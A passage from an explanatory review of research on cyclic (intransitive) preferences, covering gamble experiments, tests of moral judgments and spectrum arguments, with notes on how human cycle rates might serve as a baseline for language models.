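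Across the 18 students, 10.9% of triples were cycles for Tversky's gambles, 11.5% for the equal-value gambles and 2.7% for the goods. Each student went through the 10 pairs in a set 20 times, and each pass gave 10 triples, for a total of 200 triples per student in each set. The rate was probably lower for goods because someone who loves coffee and never buys paperbacks can easily choose between them, while gamble prizes of $25.20 and $23.80 are too similar to make the choice easy.

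One student passed the test comfortably despite giving 55 cycles in 200 triples (27.5%) for the equal-value gambles, slightly more than coin flips would give. This student may have had no firm preference between the gambles. Someone who strictly followed the 10-point rule would have given cycles on 50% of the triples from Tversky's gambles, so an average of 10.9% rules out that most people follow it closely, but a few might.

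### How many people repeat the predicted cycle

Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked for those few by giving Tversky's gambles to about 1,400 people. Each person answered every pair twice, with the positions of the gambles swapped. They mainly tested the priority heuristic, a version of the lexicographic semiorder that Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006 to describe how most people choose. For the gambles A, C and E, it predicts that people will choose A over C, C over E and E over A.

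| How people saw the chances | People | Gave the predicted cycle twice | Gave the reverse cycle twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 417 | 5 | 5 |
| Numbers, with prizes 100 times larger | 327 | 1 | 1 |
| Pie charts, half of the group also with numbers | 321 | 6 | 2 |
| Pie charts only, online recruits | 201 | 7 | 0 |
| Pie charts with numbers, online recruits | 139 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 1,405 | 20 (1.4%) | 8 (0.6%) |

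Cycles were much more common in a single pass. Across all five groups, 215 of about 2,800 passes through these three questions (7.7%) produced a cycle. Most of these cycles did not recur when the same person answered again. Most people who answered consistently ranked the gambles by the chance of winning, from E down to A.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez used the true-and-error model to estimate what percentage of people had cyclic preferences. Their estimate for the first group was 5%, but it fell to 3% when they allowed error rates to differ between more and less consistent people. The estimate was 1% for the larger prizes and just under 6% among people who saw only pie charts. The hypothesis that nobody was intransitive fitted the data from the pie-chart condition significantly worse.

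People may see two similar slices of a pie chart as equal and then weigh chance against prize in the ordinary way, which would explain the cycles without a cyclic rule. To check this, Birnbaum and Gutierrez added two choices for one group. In the first, people chose between a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25) and a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25). The second had the same prizes, but with 95% chances. Someone who considers one attribute at a time should ignore the chances, since they are equal within each choice, and pick the same kind of gamble in both. Yet 190 of the 321 people consistently took the safer gamble when the chance was 5% and the riskier one when it was 95%. So did 26 of the 37 people in the group who met Tversky's criterion. Most of the people who looked intransitive were therefore not following a lexicographic semiorder.

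These results make it unlikely that most people use such a rule, but they don't explain why the earlier studies found so many more cases. Using Tversky's criterion, Birnbaum and Gutierrez found cases among 8% and 9% of people in the two groups that saw numbers, and 17% and 27% in the two that saw only pie charts. The 27% is close to the earlier figures, so much of the gap comes from the display and from whether researchers require a person to repeat the cycle.

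### Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries

In *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna used lotteries designed to make people compare outcomes instead of similar probabilities. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. One triple was:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

X is more likely than not to pay more than Y, Y to pay more than Z, and Z to pay more than X. Someone who always picks the option that will probably pay more therefore chooses in a cycle. The average prizes are £11 for X, £10 for Y and £12.33 for Z, so someone who maximised the average prize would choose Z over X and X over Y.

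Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the results as evidence that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference, even after allowing for random variation. Butler and Pogrebna designed the lotteries to produce one cycle but found more of the reverse cycle, which regret could explain.

In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) reports an average violation rate of 18% across 11 triples in their data. The rate was 44% in the four triples with the most violations, but he warns that this figure is partly due to chance, because those triples were chosen for their high rates. He then retested the four triples in two studies. In the first, 22 people answered each question 60 times, and the overall violation rate was 14%. One person showed the most-probable-winner cycle, and 6 others showed signs of cyclic preferences on at least one triple for part of the study.

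The second study was larger and shorter, with 220 students answering each question four times over two blocks. Birnbaum had set aside another 40 because they often contradicted themselves. Students gave a cycle in 304 of 3,520 passes through a triple (8.6%). They gave the same cycle twice within a block on 41 of 1,760 occasions (2.3%). If everyone had been transitive, errors at the estimated rates would have produced about 10 such repetitions, so chance probably doesn't explain all 41. The rate of cyclic preferences estimated with the true-and-error model was about 3%.

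Few of the students cycled persistently. A cycle was the most frequent pattern for 8 of the 220, but only 3 of these gave it more than 5 times out of 16. The excluded students made far more errors and showed no sign of systematic cycles, so leaving them out did not hide many intransitive people.

It isn't clear why the rate fell from 14% to 3% for the same lotteries. Birnbaum suggests that 22 people may have been too few for a reliable estimate, and that some of them began to cycle only after many sessions. He also added questions in which one lottery was better than the other in every respect, which may have changed how people approached the rest. But Butler and Pogrebna's study had the highest rate of the three, even though it was about as short as the one with 220 students. Birnbaum compares cyclic preferences to friction in a physics experiment. He accepts that they may be real, but he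 would not build a general theory of choice on a 3% effect.

### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that cyclic preferences are much more common than this. Their method relies on the well-established findings that when one option is clearly better, people choose it more reliably and more quickly. If noise caused most cycles, at least one choice in each cycle should be close, and therefore slow. A cycle of only fast choices is harder to explain as noise.

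The formal method compares the timing of all the answers to a pair. Suppose someone chooses x over y in 12 of 20 presentations. The method concludes that they prefer x only if x is also ahead among the answers given within one second, within two seconds and within every other time limit. If three of the fastest answers favour y, the result is inconclusive, despite the majority for x. If F(xy)(t) is the share of the x choices made within time t, the condition is:

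P(xy) × F(xy)(t) ≥ P(yx) × F(yx)(t) for every t

If stronger preferences lead to faster answers and the noise doesn't favour one option on average, then no model with transitive preferences can produce data in which the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, and strictly for at least one. The noise can otherwise take almost any form, including changes from one transitive ranking to another.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this to two existing data sets. One came from *Neural Signatures of Intransitive Preferences* (2010), in which Kalenscher and colleagues asked 30 people in a brain scanner to choose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. The gambles ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400. The other came from a 2015 study by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, in which 60 people each made 960 choices.

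Two of Kalenscher's participants show how the method changes the usual classification. Participant 26 chose $500 over $475 in 55% of presentations, $475 over $450 in 80%, and $450 over $500 in 60%. The smaller prize always came with a better chance of winning. These majorities form the kind of cycle Tversky predicted, but the response times confirm only the first two preferences, so the cycle counts as inconclusive. Participant 27 chose $400 over $425 in 65% of presentations, $425 over $450 in 90%, and $450 over $400 in 60%. The response times confirm all three preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count the cycle as genuine.

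Participant 27's cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's. At each small step, this person gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, but took the larger prize when the difference in prizes was big. A lexicographic semiorder can produce this cycle if the person looks at the prize first and ignores small differences in it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the most frequent cycles in their data came from chains of small trade-offs that people reversed when they faced the whole difference at once.

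The table gives averages over people. "Sequences" are all the possible cycles among the study's gambles, including those with more than three steps.

| | Davis-Stober's data | Kalenscher's data |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in which the majority choices form a cycle | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Sequences in which the response times settle every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Of the settled sequences, those that are cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |

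The last row leaves out every sequence with an inconclusive pair, so it isn't an overall rate of cyclic preferences. Confirmed cycles make up roughly 4% of all sequences in Davis-Stober's data and between 6% and 8% in Kalenscher's. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the confirmed cycles as a lower bound, since some of the inconclusive ones may also be genuine. They also found no significant difference between the first and second halves of sessions, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

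The theorem rules out every transitive model if its condition holds for a person's true choice probabilities and response times. The procedure checks the condition on estimates from a finite sample of answers, and it doesn't test whether the result could be a sampling accident. Participant 27's preference for $450 over $400 rests on about 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would have a one-in-four chance of choosing $450 at least 12 times. The response times add information, so the risk of a false cycle is lower than the choices alone suggest, but some of the confirmed cycles probably come from chance. A replication that found the same cycles in the same people would be more convincing.

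### Which rate to use for comparison

The rates in this literature run from about 1% to over 40%, largely because the studies count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, first test of 18 students | People who met his criterion | 44% |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 18 students | Cyclic triples in single passes | 11% and 12% for money, 3% for goods |
| Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 1,405 people | Single passes through one triple that gave a cycle | 8% |
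| Same study | People who gave the same cycle twice | 2% |
| Butler and Pogrebna, 11 triples | Violations, as reported by Birnbaum | 18% |
| Birnbaum, 220 students | Single passes through a triple that gave a cycle | 9% |
| Same study | Cyclic preferences after correcting for error | 3% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, two data sets | Cycles among sequences settled by response times | 19% and 14% |

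The relevant human figures for comparing raw cycle rates come from single passes through the questions, and range from 8% to 12% for money gambles. These figures are valid whatever causes the cycles. The human rate of cyclic preferences is less certain, and could be 3% or several times higher, depending on the lotteries and the method.

Mixing single-pass rates with rates of repeated cycles can make a model look far worse or better than it is. If a model gave cycles on 8% of triples in a single pass, its rate would match the 8% that Birnbaum and Gutierrez's participants gave, but would be four times the 2% of participants who repeated a cycle.

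These percentages don't apply directly to harms. Researchers designed most of the gambles to provoke cycles, so the rates are higher than an ordinary set of questions would produce. But the gambles have only a few attributes, all stated in numbers, while two harms may be hard to compare at all.

Individual rates also vary widely. For Tversky's gambles, 3 of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students gave no cycles in 200 triples, while 7 gave cycles on at least 15% of the triples. Only one student was within two percentage points of the 11% average. A model could match that average without being close to most of the students, so a human baseline should include each person's rate as well as the mean.

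## Direct tests of whether individual moral judgments are transitive

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Michel Regenwetter, Brittney Currie and three coauthors tested whether 28 people compared moral violations transitively. The violations were of seven principles from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few distinct moral concerns but weigh them differently. Wasson and colleagues followed the same approach with language models, using one-sentence scenarios. For example, they asked whether it is worse for a boy to set traps for stray cats (physical care) or for a professor to give a student a bad grade out of dislike (fairness).

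All 28 people gave answers consistent with weak stochastic transitivity, in which a person has one ranking and picks the lower-ranked option in any pair no more than half the time. Their answers were also consistent with the random utility model, in which a person draws on several rankings. The high-certainty model fitted poorly, so people did not follow a single ranking closely. The random utility model did best in Bayesian model selection, which rates a model by how well it predicts the data across all the probabilities it allows. All three models are transitive, so this result only shows which kind of transitivity fits best.

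Wasson and colleagues note that most of the 28 people ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. This makes many triples easy to answer without a cycle. Someone who always puts physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom can only give cycles among the other five principles, which form 10 of the 35 triples. Even if this person guessed every comparison among those five, they would average 2.5 cycles, or 7% of all triples.

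Regenwetter, Currie and their coauthors call their study the first mathematically correct test of transitivity in moral preferences. Regenwetter had earlier objected to measures of intransitivity that lack a model of how people choose. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) wrote a commentary criticising the numerical index that Kalenscher's team had used to identify intransitive people in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. They reclassified the same participants using weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings.

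The 28 passes do not imply a low cycle rate, since even someone who flips a coin for every answer satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and random utility. The high-certainty test fit poorly, which suggests that many participants varied their answers enough to give cyclic answers fairly often.

### What "consistent with" means for a limited number of answers

Researchers see only a sample of each person's answers, so a statistical test rejects transitivity only if the answers depart from it by more than chance could easily explain. If the test doesn't reject transitivity, the answers are consistent with it, but they may also be consistent with cyclic preferences.

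The power of a test, meaning the probability that it detects a real violation, depends on how often each person answers each pair and on how strong the cyclic preferences are. For example, a study might present three pairs 20 times each and accept a cycle only if the person gives the cyclic answer at least 15 times on every pair. Someone with no preference on a pair would reach 15 about 2% of the time. The table shows how often this rule would detect someone with cyclic preferences.

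| Probability of the cyclic answer on each pair | Chance of at least 15 out of 20 on one pair | Chance on all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 97% |

In this example, a person whose choices follow each preference in a cycle 60% of the time would almost always pass the transitivity test. A test of all 21 pairs at once would have different figures, but it would also miss weak cycles more often than strong ones. This matters for moral comparisons because the high-certainty result suggests that many preferences were weak or changeable.

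The 28 passes are still informative, because with seven items only 0.24% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, the same as the share of complete answer patterns that contain no cycle. A person with strong preferences that followed no ranking would be very likely to fail. The passes are therefore good evidence that strong, pervasive cycles are not the norm in moral judgment, but much weaker evidence against an occasional cycle among three principles that a person finds about equally important.

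### Why 28 people cannot exclude a minority

Even a perfect test could miss cyclic moral preferences if few people have them. If 3% of people had them, the rate Birnbaum estimated for choices between lotteries, a random sample of 28 would include none of those people 43% of the time. Researchers would need to sample 99 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

If the test always detected a cyclic respondent, finding none among 28 randomly chosen people would rule out, with 95% confidence, a share of cyclic people above about 10%. If it detected only half of them, the limit would be about 20%. The study therefore can't show whether cyclic preferences are rarer for moral violations than for gambles. But it is evidence against a rate as high as the 44% of students who met Tversky's criterion, provided the test could detect cycles like theirs.

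### What pooling different scenarios can hide

Researchers can repeat a comparison with the same two scenarios or with new ones that violate the same two principles. Wasson and colleagues cite the study of 28 people as an example of research that combines answers across items, conditions or blocks. If the combined answers concern different scenarios, they can vary even when a person is sure of each answer.

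The poor result on the high-certainty test may partly reflect differences between scenarios. In one pair that Wasson and colleagues used, a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty) and a woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps (authority). In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot (liberty) and a woman refuses to stand for a judge (authority). Someone might always find the liberty violation worse in the first pair and the authority violation worse in the second. Combining the two pairs would then give a 0.5 probability of finding the liberty violation worse, which fails the test even though the person never changed an answer.

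Combining answers can also hide cycles, because a cycle in one set of scenarios can cancel out the reverse cycle in another.

Averaging across sets of scenarios affects random utility and weak stochastic transitivity differently. If a person satisfies random utility in every set, the average must satisfy it too, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. The average can also satisfy random utility when the separate sets don't, as happened with one language model that failed on every set. For weak stochastic transitivity, averaging can turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. Wasson and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for x over y, y over z and x over z in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking x, y, z and the second fits y, z, x, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the more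 frequent answers form a cycle.

If the human answers were pooled, passing a random utility test would be weaker evidence than passing it on each set separately. Researchers comparing people with a model should pool the answers from both in the same way or pool neither.

### Choosing how to end a war

A much larger study tested consistency without asking for pairwise comparisons. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. The country can fight on with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers on both sides, or bomb cities, which kills civilians but ends the war sooner. It can also combine the two.

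In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save all of them. Participants chose from five options:

| Soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| 6 million | 0 |
| 5 million | 1 million |
| 3 million | 2 million |
| 2 million | 3 million |
| 0 | 4 million |

Each participant answered 21 scenarios, with between two and seven options each. The number of soldiers at risk varied from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Participants answered the whole series twice, once with conscripted soldiers and civilians who had opposed the war, and once where either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war.

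Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), a standard from economics for choices between different amounts of two or more goods. Here the goods are civilians spared and soldiers saved. If a person picks option x when y is also available, the choice reveals that x is at least as right as y. If x is at least as good as y for both groups and better for one of them, x counts as strictly more right, even if the person was never asked to compare them. These relations can form chains across scenarios, and GARP requires that if a chain shows x to be at least as right as y, no other evidence shows y to be strictly more right than x.

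Guzmán and colleagues give an example of three choices that together break this rule. Each pair below lists civilians spared, then soldiers saved, in millions.

| Scenario | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (2, 2) |
| Second | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |
| Third | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 5), (0, 7) | (0, 7) |

In the first scenario, the person prefers (2, 2) to (1, 4). Since (1, 4) saves more soldiers than (1, 3) and spares as many civilians, (2, 2) must also be better than (1, 3). In the second, the person picks (1, 3) when (0, 7) is available. In the third, they pick (0, 7) when (2, 3) is available, and (2, 3) is clearly better than (2, 2). Their judgments therefore form a cycle in which (2, 2) is better than (1, 3), (1, 3) is better than (0, 7), and (0, 7) is better than (2, 2).

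This loop passes through five options, including (1, 4) and (2, 3). The counting method records one violation for each of the 10 pairs among them, plus one for each of the five options, because the loop implies that each is better than itself. Three choices therefore produce 15 violations. Someone answering all 21 scenarios can make up to 152 violations, and random answers produce a median of 61.

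The table gives the results for the version with conscripts and civilians who had opposed the war, along with simulated respondents for comparison.

| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who ever chose a compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulation: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulation: each answer drawn from participants' answers to that scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
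| Simulation: a consistent participant with one answer changed at random | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants made no violations. The simulation that draws on participants' answers reproduces how the group responded to each scenario but doesn't account for whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. Its median was 45, so following the general trend isn't enough to produce consistent answers.

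Between versions, 78% of people also changed some of their judgments, and 92% of those people still made seven or fewer violations within each version. The soldiers' willingness to fight evidently mattered to them, and they applied the new judgment consistently. A researcher who combined the two versions could have found contradictions that weren't in either one.

The 29% of participants with at least one violation were not necessarily inconsistent in their moral views. In the simulation, randomly changing one answer produced a violation 61% of the time. If about half the participants had each made one such slip, or roughly one in every 44 answers overall, 29% of all participants would have had violations. About 11% would then have had more than seven violations, but 6% actually did. Real slips may cause fewer violations because people who misclick probably pick an option close to the one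 they meant.

### Why choosing from a list is a different test

The war study is strong evidence that most people make orderly trade-offs between two numbers. It is much weaker evidence about how often they would give cyclic answers when comparing unlike harms in pairs. A participant who picks one of five options doesn't show how they rank the other four. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could pick A from a list of all three, and that choice would not reveal the cycle.

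The six scenarios with only two options don't fill this gap. In each, participants choose between sparing 1 million civilians and saving 2 to 7 million soldiers, depending on the scenario. Their answers can reveal someone who would sacrifice the civilians to save 2 million soldiers but not to save 3 million. However, the scenarios don't include three different harms for which every pair is a real choice.

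People may also choose differently from a list than from a pair. In the attraction effect, for example, people become more likely to choose one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) studied this effect in ethical decisions and traced part of the variation in it to differences in how individuals rank the options' features. Researchers therefore can't simply use a person's choices from a list in place of their pairwise answers.

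In the war study, 367 of the 1,745 participants (21%) chose the same extreme every time in both versions, always sparing every civilian or always saving every soldier. Neither policy can violate GARP in these scenarios, so these participants satisfied it without weighing civilians' lives against soldiers' lives.

At least one inflexible rule produces compromises that satisfy GARP, although Guzmán and colleagues argue that none could and that compromises are therefore more informative. The options were ordered from no civilian deaths to the maximum, and the rule is to pick the middle option, or the later of the two middle options when the number of options is even. In all 21 scenarios, this gives the same choice as picking the option with the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, with ties going to the option that saves more soldiers. Someone who follows the rule therefore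 never violates GARP, even without reading the numbers.

This rule can't explain all the results. Participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers, and they gave civilians more weight when the soldiers had volunteered. Those patterns suggest that many people did weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. But neither a low violation count nor an absence of cycles proves that a person did so.

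The numbers don't convert into cycle rates either. The median of 61 violations out of a possible 152 for random answers is not comparable to 25% of triples, because one loop can count as 15 violations. GARP also relies on assumptions that a simple cycle count doesn't need, including that saving more people is always better. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that the test could misclassify someone who ranks options consistently but doesn't share these assumptions. To use their study as a baseline, a researcher would have to give a model the same scenarios and count violations in the same way.

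### Paired comparisons of crimes and offences

Long before these studies, in 1927, L. L. Thurstone had students compare the seriousness of offences in pairs and used the results to place the offences on a scale. A scale of this kind can't be used to calculate how often individuals give cyclic answers, because it summarises how many people chose each offence in a pair and omits which answers came from the same person.

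A modern version has the same limitation. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* asked British and American survey respondents to compare scenarios that violated five moral foundations, and analysed the answers with a Bradley–Terry model. In its basic form, this model gives every item a positive score s and assumes that

P(xy) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y))

In this model, an item with a higher score is always more likely to win a comparison, so the fitted probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity no matter how respondents answered. Researchers can use the scores to compare how much liberals and conservatives care about each moral foundation, but not to test transitivity.

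Even if the model fits perfectly, many people could still have given cyclic answers. Suppose three offences, x, y and z, have scores of 4, 2 and 1. The model predicts that two thirds of people will judge x worse than y, two thirds will judge y worse than z, and four fifths will judge x worse than z. The table shows two groups of 15 people whose answers match these predictions exactly.

| Answers | People in group 1 | People in group 2 |
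|---|---|---|
| Ranking x, y, z | 8 | 7 |
| Ranking y, x, z | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking x, z, y | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking z, y, x | 3 | 0 |
| Cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x | 0 | 3 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 5 |

Both groups would receive the same scale, although nobody in group 1 gives a cycle and 8 of the 15 people in group 2 do. Researchers need the original answers from respondents who compared all three pairs in a triple to calculate a cycle rate from a scaling study.

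## Trading severity of harm against numbers of people, and spectrum sequences

The seven moral principles differ in kind, which makes violations of them hard to compare. Harms can also differ in degree, as when one outcome hurts a few people badly and another hurts many people slightly. Philosophers have built sequences of such outcomes in which almost every reader feels drawn to give cyclic answers, and some of these philosophers think those answers are correct.

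### The spectrum argument

In *Hedonic value*, Rachels (1998) compares nine headaches. The first is an agonizing migraine that lasts five minutes. Each of the others is somewhat less painful than the one before but lasts about twice as long, and the ninth is a full day of pain only slightly worse than being unconscious. Rachels judges each headache after the first to be worse than the one before it, because a moderate drop in pain doesn't make up for having it twice as long. But he doesn't think the day of mild pain is worse than the five minutes of agony, and most of the migraine sufferers he asked said they would choose the day of mild pain.

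His second sequence covers a much wider range. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony. In each of the 25 outcomes that follow, the pain is slightly less intense and lasts 100 times longer, so the last one, Z, is 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain. Again, each step seems to make things worse, but Z does not seem worse than A.

If both judgments are right, "worse than" is not transitive. The judgments don't form a cycle by themselves, because if Z is not worse than A, the two could be equally bad. A cycle requires that A be worse than Z, which Rachels also believes.

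Larry Temkin published a similar sequence in 1996, running from two years of torture to a hangnail that lasts for thousands of years. He too concludes that "worse than" may not be transitive. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, finds three claims behind these examples:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. Unpleasant experiences range from extreme pain to very mild discomfort, with distinguishable levels in between.
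3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is preferable to extreme pain for a significant time.

These sequences describe a single person's pain. To turn them into moral comparisons for people or language models, a researcher can replace the length of the pain with the number of people who suffer it, so that each step in the spectrum sequence makes the harm slightly milder and the group much larger. This raises a question that the original examples avoid, because someone may agree that a longer headache is worse for one person but doubt that headaches in different people add up in the same way.

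### Which judgment to give up

Anyone who wants to keep transitivity must reject either one of the steps or the comparison between the two ends. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve first objected, in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (2003), that the claims might all be true without contradiction. The first claim is that from any level of pain there is some reduction small enough to be outweighed by a longer duration. But the reductions might have to shrink with each step. If agony is 100, mild pain is 10, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the pain falls to 91, then 82.9, and so on, but never reaches 10.

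Carlson replies that this problem is easy to fix. If the same small reduction works at every level, a finite number of steps leads from agony to mild pain, such as 45 steps with a reduction of 2 points. People also can't distinguish infinitely many levels of pain, so the shrinking steps would soon stop being noticeable. The fixed-step version of the claim seems just as plausible as the original, so the objection doesn't weaken the argument much.

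One could instead argue that Z really is worse than A, and that we fail to see it because we can't imagine 10⁵⁰ years. Rachels considers an argument for this. Suppose a million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony, and a long period is as bad as the sum of its parts. A year contains about 10 million three-second periods, so 10¹³ years of mild pain (10 million times a million) would be worse than a year of agony, and Z lasts far longer than 10¹³ years. (Rachels puts the number of periods at 10 billion, which is too high, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

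Rachels admits that he can't tell by intuition whether a million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony. He says it isn't, because the opposite answer would conflict with his other judgments, including that Z is not worse than A. This is a weak defence, since he trusts an intuition about 10⁵⁰ years over the possibility that mild pain adds up. The headache example is more persuasive because everyone knows what a day is like, and Rachels thinks it could refute transitivity even without the second sequence.

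Another option is to explain why each step seems worse even if some are not. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2006) does this for a related puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A person wears a machine that delivers an electric current. Once a week they may raise the current by one of 1,000 tiny increments and receive $10,000, but they can never lower it. Every increase seems worth the money, yet at the highest setting the person would give back all the money to be free of the pain.

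Voorhoeve and Binmore think the person compares neighbouring settings by treating the pain as similar and looking only at the money. The difference in pain, which the person ignored at every step, then decides the comparison between the first setting and the last. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Voorhoeve applied the same explanation to the sequences of Rachels and Temkin. Neighbouring outcomes in these sequences look similar in intensity but very different in duration, so people go by duration until they compare the two ends.

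### Testing the similarity heuristic on health-care choices

Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, tested whether people choose in this way when other people's health is at stake. They describe the similarity heuristic as three stages for choosing between options with two attributes:

1. If one option is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one, choose it.
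2. Otherwise, if the options look similar on exactly one attribute, ignore that attribute and choose by the other.
3. Otherwise, use some other criterion, which the heuristic doesn't specify.

This differs slightly from a lexicographic semiorder, which always starts with the same attribute.

The experiment had 82 participants, nearly three quarters of them students. In each question, they chose which of two groups of patients Britain's National Health Service should treat. Treatment would restore patients to perfect health. Untreated patients would spend the rest of their lives at a stated level of health, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Participants answered 16 questions three times each, in random order. Voorhoeve and colleagues excluded three people who repeatedly chose the clearly worse option in a question meant to check attention, which left 79.

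Ten of the questions covered every pair of these five groups:

| Group | Health if untreated | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

The patients in B are worse off than those in A, and treating them produces a larger total gain. A utilitarian, who maximises the total, would therefore treat B, and so would someone who gives priority to the worst off. Both would choose the later group in each of the other pairs too, for the same reasons. The only reason to choose the earlier group is that it has more patients.

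Someone who uses the similarity heuristic may still choose A over B, because gains of 0.05 and 0.09 look similar but 48 and 27 patients do not. When groups are further apart in the list, the gains no longer look similar, and the person might instead help those who are worse off. The next table gives the share of participants who chose the larger, healthier group at least two times out of three.

| Distance in the list | Share choosing the larger group |
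|---|---|
| Neighbours | A over B 58%, B over C 54%, C over D 52%, D over E 38% |
| Two places apart | A over C 42%, B over D 24%, C over E 24% |
| Three places apart | A over D 32%, B over E 30% |
| Four places apart | A over E 23% |

The pattern fits the heuristic well, apart from the low figure for D over E. Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest that 15 and 12 patients also look similar, in which case the heuristic gives no answer at the second stage.

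The remaining questions used groups that differed greatly in both size and health. In one, participants could treat 10 people with a health level of 0.05 or 50 people with a level of 0.80. Treating the 50 gives the larger total gain, 10.0 against 9.5, but only 14% chose them. Nearly half the participants (49%) chose A over B and also chose these 10 over the 50. They accepted a lower total gain in both questions, to help the better-off group in the first and the worse-off group in the second. Their choices are hard to explain as a failed attempt to maximise the total.

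Voorhoeve and colleagues also matched each participant with the rule that best predicted their answers. This was the similarity heuristic for 33 of the 79 participants (42%), always helping the worse off for 28, always helping the larger group for 10, and maximising the total gain for 4. For the other 4, maximising the total gain tied with always helping the worse off. The heuristic had an advantage because the researchers could count either only neighbouring groups as similar or also groups two places apart, depending on which fitted the participant better. When they counted only neighbours, the heuristic still did best for 37%.

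### How many participants gave cycles

Each participant answered each pair three times, and Voorhoeve and colleagues treated the more frequent answer as the participant's preference, so they were looking for violations of weak stochastic transitivity. They found cycles in 32 of the 79 participants' answers (41%). For 28 of these participants, the cycle ran in the direction that similarity predicts, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Similarity doesn't explain the other 4 participants' cycles.

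Random error can produce one kind of cycle more often than the other, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. So Voorhoeve and colleagues aren't quite right that it would produce both kinds equally often, and that an imbalance of 28 to 4 must therefore have another cause. For example, someone who always wants to help the worse off might give the wrong answer 30% of the time for neighbouring groups and 5% of the time for groups two places apart. Asking about each pair three times and taking the more frequent answer reduces these error rates to about 22% and 1%. This person gives the predicted cycle on A, B and C when both neighbouring answers are wrong and the third is right, which happens 4.6% of the time. The reverse cycle happens only 0.4% of the time.

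Across all five groups, about 12% of people like this would give at least one of the predicted cycles, well below the observed 35%. But if they gave the wrong answer 40% of the time when comparing neighbouring groups, about 28% would. So the cycle counts alone don't rule out that people were close to guessing on the hardest pairs.

The participants' written explanations are better evidence. When explaining their choice between A and B, 41% said the health gains were similar. One wrote that A helped 21 more people and "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". For the choice between A and E, only 2.5% mentioned similar gains, and 63% said they wanted to help the worse off. People may invent reasons after the fact, but these reasons changed between the two choices as the heuristic predicts.

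These results show that many people can use the heuristic for moral choices, but 41% is not a general rate of cyclic moral preferences. The researchers picked the numbers to make the health gains look similar, and the screen showed the health levels in smaller type than the numbers of patients. The 41% is also the share of people with at least one cycle, not the share of triples that are cyclic. Someone who chose between neighbouring groups by number of patients and between all other pairs by severity would have cycles in 3 of the 10 triples that five groups form, a cycle rate of 30%.

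### How the choice of outcomes sets the cycle rate

A sequence of seven outcomes shows how strongly the cycle rate depends on the items. In each outcome, some number of people are in pain for a month.

| Outcome | People | Pain (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 million | 4 |
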